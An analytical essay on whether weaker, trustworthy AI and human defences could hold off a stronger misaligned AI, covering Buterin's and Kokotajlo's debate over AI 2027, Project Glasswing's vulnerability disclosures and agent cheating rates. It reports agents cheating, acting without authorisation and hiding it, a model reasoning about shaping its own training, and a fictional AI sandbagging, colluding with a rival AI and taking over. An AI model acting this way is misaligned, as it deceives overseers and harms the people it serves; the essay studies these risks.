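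*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported in August that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Choosing a helper from a different leading laboratory may make it less likely to share the attacker's particular faults, but models from two laboratories can have the same kind of fault.

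### Can good behaviour show that an AI is loyal?

People usually decide whether to trust an AI by watching what it does. This works badly if the AI behaves well because it knows its behaviour will affect its training.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found signs of such reasoning in GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that did best on Epoch's index of hacking and computer security. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally considered, unprompted, that training might reinforce its current actions and so shape what later models would do. Their best guess is that the model developed this habit from trying to work out what its training rewarded.

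A misaligned AI would need this ability to pretend to be aligned until its training was over. GLM-5.3 didn't appear to be doing that. It seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. A loyal AI that resisted corruption could be a better ally, but an AI with bad goals could protect its goals in the same way, and people would see good behaviour from both. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for this reasoning throughout training instead of examining only the finished model.

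OpenAI researchers had a related problem with one of their experimental models. After training that focused on its abilities, the model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how its developers might be testing it that the researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was in a test. That uncertainty makes a good test result hard to interpret.

Asking the weaker AI whether it would take the human side may not help. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

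More recent results show that cheating is far from uniform. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In an example that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The rates below come from Gray Swan's tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test:

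| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If these rates carried over to repairing 1,000 insecure programs, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about 628. They might not, since Gray Swan chose its scenarios to reveal cheating, and everyday work may prompt less of it. But a defender who picks a helper by price or ability alone could choose a very unreliable one. The developer's name is also a poor guide, since three Google models had cheating rates ranging from 8 to almost 63 percent.

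The figures contain evidence against both sides of the argument about lag. Kokotajlo expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading companies, made all seven of the models that cheated least on this test. InternetUA also reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most. Hospitals and small countries could fall back on these models if they lost access to the best closed ones, so the defenders with the longest lag may also have the least trustworthy AI.

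Cheating on a small task is different from helping to overthrow humanity, but the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) suggests that the same tendency could do more harm where more is at stake. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research that gives some evidence for a connection, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If a model almost never cheats on small tasks, that is weaker evidence that it would behave well on more serious ones. It may be honest, or it may recognise that it is in a test, or it may have no reason to cheat until the stakes are much higher.

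### What would justify trust?

Since observed behaviour is such limited evidence, the best grounds for trust are ones that don't depend on knowing an AI's motives.

A simple tool is easier to trust than an agent because it has less to gain from a takeover. In Carlsmith's account, an AI seeks power only if it makes plans and cares about what happens well after its task is over. A program that only searches code for security holes, and starts afresh with each file, does neither, so on this account it would not seek power. An attacker might still deceive it, and it will probably be less capable than an agent. Drexler proposes dividing difficult work among limited systems. In his proposal, some AIs propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and specialised AIs carry it out in stages while others report on progress.

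Independent developers protect people from faults that come with a particular way of training. Suppose ten AIs inspect the power-station update, and each has a 30 percent chance of reporting the flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will miss it less than 3 percent of the time (0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.028). Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that all ten have a common fault that keeps every one of them silent. The chance that nobody reports the flaw rises to:

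0.1 + 0.9 × 0.028 ≈ 0.125

Doubling the number of inspectors to twenty reduces this only to about 10 percent, and adding more inspectors with the same fault would not lower it further. Adding a few AIs with different designs, training data and owners would help more. Demski objected that leading companies differ too little for this to work well. The companies that differ most may also be in rival countries, and Kokotajlo remarked that American leaders wouldn't and shouldn't trust an AI built in China to advise them.

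People need the least trust in an AI when they can check its work. If an AI reports a hole in a program, an engineer can confirm that the hole exists, repair it and test the repair, even if the AI is disloyal or a rival government owns it. But the engineer has no comparable way to check a report that no holes remain. A disloyal AI would therefore do its damage mainly by leaving holes out of its reports.

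Concealing a flaw is riskier for an AI when several AIs inspect the same work. If nine conceal a flaw and one honest, capable AI reports it, people can verify the report and have reason to suspect the other nine. For this kind of work, defenders need at least one AI that is loyal and good enough to find the flaw, but they don't need to know beforehand which one it is. Much of the other work they might want from AI, such as planning a war strategy or judging a rival's intentions, can't be checked this way.

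Even where people can check an AI's advice, they may not take the time. *Takeover Not Required* describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team study every trade its AI recommends, and the other follows the advice without review. The second firm makes far more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades each day. A power company under attack would face the same choice, with minutes to decide whether to install a repair that its engineers would normally test for a week.

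## Would the defences be built in time?

An honest AI only a few months behind the leader protects nobody until people act on its work. Someone has to install the repaired software or fit the air filters, and that depends on regulators, building owners and volunteer programmers who are busy with other things. Much of Buterin and Kokotajlo's disagreement is about whether people could do this before an attack. A small real-world test came in 2026, when Anthropic gave defenders early access to a model with unusual hacking skill.

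### The race ending

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it gives almost no weight to what people want.

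At this point people still have useful weaker AI, and it catches Agent-4. Agent-3, an older system, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been trying to do those tasks badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' warning to the *New York Times*, and the government joins the company in an oversight committee. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

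The scenario's two endings divide at that vote. The race ending continues like this:

1. **November 2027.** Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose purpose is to keep Agent-4 safe and powerful. OpenBrain has three older systems watch it, but two are obsolete and the third is Agent-4.
2. **December 2027.** Senior officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice. It could perhaps stage a coup already, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits.
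3. **2028.** Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each warn their own government about the other side's weapons. Both countries set up special zones, free of the usual rules, where AI-run factories make a million new robots a month by the end of the year.
4. **2029.** The two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The real bargain is between the AIs.
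5. **Mid-2030.** Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, waits until almost everyone carries them, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors.

According to the scenario, people probably last had a plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027, two and a half years before the attack. From then on, the attacker designs the weapons, runs the factories and advises the politicians. A defence that depends on any of these has to be in place and under someone else's control before 2028.

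### Eighteen times less transmission

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) leaves aside whether superhuman AI will come as soon as the scenario predicts. He objects that in the scenario everyone else's abilities "stay in roughly the same place" while the leading AI's grow rapidly. He bases this partly on the scenario's infographic, in which medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He thinks people with such medicine would probably also have a wearable device that could detect an infection and inject a remedy.

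Kokotajlo sees no contradiction. He imagines that by 2028 the leading companies have bought, merged with or crushed their competitors, so nearly all new technology comes from AIs that share the same misaligned goals. People get the cures because the AIs have no reason to withhold them, but no independent developer is left to invent the wearable device.

Buterin's most detailed example is defence against disease, for which he gives rough figures:

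- Air filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps reduce transmission by a factor of 4.
- Automatic tests tell people within hours that they have caught something, and quarantine reduces transmission by a factor of 3.
- Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the nose and lungs reduces it by a factor of 1.5.

Together, these make 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Buterin puts the combined effect at a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, and says it would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, "even measles".

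Measles is a demanding test because one case is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 other people if nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out only if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. An eighteenfold reduction would achieve this if the starting number were 12, leaving 0.67, but not quite if it were 18, leaving exactly 1. With only a tenfold reduction, measles would keep spreading even if the starting number were 12. Buterin's claim is therefore right near the top of his range but not at the bottom.

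Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure works equally well on whatever transmission the others have left. They may overlap instead. Suppose a sick person would infect 15 people in public places and 3 at home. Clean air and quarantine both work well in public, but neither helps the family:

| Measure | Infected in public | Infected at home | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
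| None | 15 | 3 | 18 | none |
| Clean air | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 times |
| Quarantine | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 times |
| Both | 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 | 5.5 times |

Each measure achieves Buterin's figure on its own, but together they achieve 5.5 instead of 12. Adding the immune boost brings the total down to 2.2, so the outbreak keeps growing. Measures can also reinforce one another, since health workers with fewer cases can trace each case faster. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

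Coverage matters at least as much. Suppose the equipment cuts a disease from 18 new cases per case to 1. If a tenth of transmission happens where people have none of this equipment, each case still causes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 18 = 2.7 new cases. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put lamps and filters in our buildings by then. But the factories are built in zones where governments have waived the rules, whereas installing the filters would require permission from millions of building owners.

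The detection he describes needs much less equipment. The plan in the race ending works only if nobody notices the infections, and machines at a limited number of airports and hospitals could detect them by reading the genetic sequence of every virus in the air, including unknown ones.

A reader of Kokotajlo's post thought an attacker would prepare better. It could design a virus that the usual filters miss, poison the water at the same time, make preparing for disaster look ridiculous, and keep a list of the people who prepared anyway. Buterin accepts that such a war would be extremely dangerous, but he hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already has a lot to lose. His argument fits Consensus-1 well, since it delays its betrayal in *AI 2027* to make success more certain. A patient attacker might also use the delay to remove the detectors.

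### Software that stays secure

Buterin believes that in the long run computer security strongly favours defence, whereas many security experts think defenders can at best repair flaws quickly as people discover them. If only the attacker has a superhuman program for finding flaws, the attacker will find plenty, but once developers have one too, they can search every program before releasing it, so the attacker sees only the flaws that remain. He also points to a falling number of bugs per thousand lines in carefully written code, although his trend line comes from a survey compiled by an AI research tool.

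He expects some flaws to survive because people's intentions are complicated and hard to put into a program, and others because security in some software isn't important enough to pay for. He argues that neither kind bears on whether an attacker can take control of the machines that keep us alive. If 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed can't write code without holes that would allow this, he adds, then superintelligence is far weaker than *AI 2027* supposes.

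Cybersecurity is the one of Buterin's three domains where a weaker AI might hold off a stronger one indefinitely. A correct mathematical proof that a program never reveals a password stays correct however clever the attacker is. The proof covers only what its author thought to state, and it assumes that the chip works as described, which is why Buterin also wants hardware that people can verify. But his argument is about what software will eventually be like. A water company's existing programs have no such proofs, and the company will keep using them until somebody pays for new ones.

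### An adviser against a persuader

Better defences are no use if a superhuman AI convinces people that they don't need them. Buterin wants people to run a loyal AI on their own devices, so that the persuader would face each person "plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". His early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. He admits that getting such an AI to everybody in a few years would be very hard, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions. Many of them already consult several AIs.

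Even a loyal analyser would have difficulty countering Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. Agent-5 succeeds through ordinary lobbying and office politics, partly because its advice really is better than anyone else's, and the story is meant to work even if it were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. An analyser that looked for lies and scams would find little to report. It would have to notice that Agent-5 was playing down options that would weaken it, and then persuade a minister to give up her best adviser.

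### What has to be true first

Buterin says his countermeasures could protect more than a few enthusiasts only under three conditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the attacker doesn't control them all.
2. The attacker can't hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
3. The attacker doesn't control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

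He thinks most pessimists give up on the second and third too easily, and that the first depends on choices governments will make in the next few years. Governments might all buy their security from one large contractor, or combine local and open-source technology.

Finnveden doubted that police forces equipped with AI could resist a national army equipped with AI. He suggested creating the same separation inside the army by having different companies supply the AI for different units. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build armed forces that would still work if all of OpenBrain's AIs were found to be misaligned, but he didn't expect it to. Separate systems would slow the country in its race against China, officials would have trusted OpenBrain's AI since late 2027, and the AI itself would lobby against the idea. If he is right, people have to divide control of their armed forces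 before they have a strong reason to do so.

### Open models, racing and a single winner

Buterin's argument changes only some of the usual policy advice about AI. He still wants to slow down superintelligence, because ten years would leave more time to prepare than three, and thirty more still. He favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware and insists that it bind military projects too. He still supports alignment research and rules that make AI laboratories more transparent.

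Buterin disagrees with much of the AI safety field about who should have powerful AI. Opponents of open-weight models often assume that defence is hopeless, so a careful developer must reach superintelligence before anyone else gets dangerous abilities. Buterin replies that defence is hopeless mainly in worlds where one side gets far ahead. If so, keeping models closed makes people less safe, and so does joining the leading laboratory to help it beat China. He worries most about plans to build one dominant AI, align it and let it win, because nobody could resist it if the alignment failed. But he doesn't conclude that openness makes it good to speed up the most advanced AI.

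Kokotajlo agreed about open models and about the danger of a single dominant AI. Another commenter was less sure about open models, since enthusiasts routinely strip their safeguards, and attackers can use the stripped models as easily as defenders can.

Kokotajlo disagreed with Buterin only on whether to "armor the sheep", as Buterin prefers, or "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo wrote that society deals with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He would accept some misaligned AIs as long as the most powerful ones were always aligned, and he wants international regulation to bring that about. Buterin worries that a powerful AI could take over whatever system people had built to hunt wolves. The better approach may depend on the danger. Armour may work against software attacks, since a security update can reach a billion phones, but there is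 no cheap armour against a swarm of drones.

### Where was the defence against chatbots?

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky challenged everyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI, though he hadn't read Buterin's essay. By mid-2025 there were reports of "AI-induced psychosis", in which people developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of these delusions, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had neither shut down experiments that make viruses more dangerous nor invested heavily in defences against the next pandemic.

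The chatbot example counts against the idea that useful AI leads to defences by itself. It is weaker evidence about dangers people expect, since few developers had planned for delusions. Banks and software companies, which expect attacks, spend money on security every year without waiting for a catastrophe. The pandemic example is harder to answer, because that danger was familiar and had just killed millions of people, but still didn't lead to the air filters and virus detectors on Buterin's list.

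Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own version of the scenario. It would need a page on the defences people could start building now, a page on the point where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and up to three pages on how misaligned AIs fail to take over even though political and business leaders trust them. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to make the timing work, because anyone able to build the analysers would start too late.

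This test is reasonable because a defence that sounds plausible in isolation may need a builder, a budget and a customer that no longer exist in the scenario. But the result depends heavily on the scenario's starting assumptions. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and says his arguments get stronger with longer timelines, and Kokotajlo accepts this.

His own group, the AI Futures Project, has since changed the starting point in another way. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies were close to the lead at the start of 2026. This removes one obstacle to Buterin's plan, the lack of a second strong AI, but it doesn't show that that second AI would be trustworthy.

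### Slow adoption holds up both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology, and that organisations are especially cautious where mistakes can kill people. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads in a similar way, nobody will put an AI in charge of hospitals or armies for a long time, so it can't quickly gain control of them.

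The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that much of the adoption had already happened, since professionals such as doctors were consulting chatbots without asking permission. Some institutions in its scenario, *AI 2027*, still move slowly. New medicines pass through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed, and in 2026 purchasing rules delay the Pentagon's use of AI. The rules stop holding it back in 2028, when generals reluctantly take humans out of decisions because they fear China.

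Both sides mostly discuss how adoption affects the AI's power, but it also affects the defenders. Suppose a hospital takes two years to approve any new software. During that time a misaligned AI can't betray the hospital as a trusted assistant, but the hospital's old programs stay vulnerable to any AI that breaks in from outside. Slow adoption therefore protects well against the attacker in the race ending, which needs governments to hand it factories and weapons, but poorly against the one in Yudkowsky's story, which needs an email account and a laboratory that fills orders.

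In *AI 2027*, weapons factories face few rules and medicine faces many, which is the worst pattern for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, which would require faster AI adoption, at least in the parts of society responsible for defence.

### The head start of April 2026

Nine months after Yudkowsky asked why nobody builds defences beforehand, Anthropic tried to build some. On 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access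 to organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use.

It widened access in stages over the next six months, although American export controls interrupted this for a time:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview |
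| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and health care | Mythos Preview, once they met security requirements |
| June | The public | Claude Fable 5, which blocked work useful for both attack and defence |
| 21 August | Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | Scans of their own code by Mythos 5, with suggested repairs |
| 6 October | Approved security professionals | Three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models |

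Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated in June that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and programmers would probably need access to the best tools, about a thousand times as many as had access then. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the August arrangement reached more of them, though ordinary businesses waited four and a half months longer than Apple. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model instructions, so a criminal would find it hard to ask for an attack.

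Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to break in. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

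Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262 percent more in May, but they had also begun spending far more on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When Mythos Preview searched curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

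So the clearest gain was in writing exploits, the skill an attacker needs most. A working exploit also helps defenders by proving that a flaw is not a false alarm, but they benefit only if they then repair the flaw.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Some defenders repaired their software quickly. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Companies using a separate Anthropic tool with a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

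Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, was much slower. Anthropic publishes running totals, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the first of them on a mailing list. The later figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026):

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
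| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The backlog tripled even though the number of patches grew more than sixfold. Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about 3 patches. At that rate of patching, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because 3,225 of the reports reached maintainers without an independent check and may include false alarms. But outside experts had examined only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's list.

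People were the bottleneck at every stage. Experts had to confirm a flaw before reporting it, and Anthropic held back some confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity to report them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The security company VulnCheck judged the project much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that VulnCheck had used a narrower label in Anthropic's records, while the higher figure of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never answered the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data about such flaws, and that neither count includes what companies like Microsoft quietly repair in their own products. That omission makes the whole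 project hard to judge. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

VulnCheck also gives evidence about the quality of the reports. Of 34 later reports that became public, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Volunteers who investigate false alarms have less time for real repairs, so an AI that finds flaws carelessly can hinder the people it is supposed to help.

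Software can also remain vulnerable after a patch is released. Anthropic's figures count patches that maintainers have released, but many users install them late or never, and attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of patches are incomplete or can be bypassed, which gives attackers a hint about where to try again.

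But no disaster followed. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it might equally mean that defenders fixed the important flaws in time, or that criminals still had easier ways in. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, so the head start hadn't made every important company secure.

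Glasswing was also an easier test than the scenario in a takeover argument. The defenders had the leading AI months before most attackers had anything similar, and it reported what it found. People facing a hostile leading AI would have to rely on an older model and would get no head start. But their AI could write and test far more of the patches if they trusted it to work without human approval, and they might trust it that far after a serious attack.

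### A warning about encryption

On 30 November 2026, seven months after Glasswing began, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to stay secure against quantum computers. Three supported the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The fourth described a new attack in which a quantum computer could solve certain lattice problems much faster than experts had thought possible.

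Experts responded within days. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards that many organisations are now adopting. The group expects the attack to improve, but advised everyone to keep switching to the new standards. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, 2026).

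This went faster than Glasswing partly because there was much less to check. A few specialists could assess one attack for everyone who uses the standards, and computers had already verified the proofs. Each of the 5,087 open-source reports, by contrast, needed somebody who knew that program. The experts also didn't have to repair anything. If the attack had broken the standards, every bank, browser and phone company that had adopted them would have had to change its encryption again.

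A second warning the same week did call for action. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use had led American officials to urge a faster switch to its replacement, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's. The replacement standards already exist, but they still have to be installed in an enormous number of devices, and many of the devices' owners have never heard of the standards. Those owners can't examine the evidence for hurrying, because publishing it would help attackers. A later switch also won't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored to read once they are able to.
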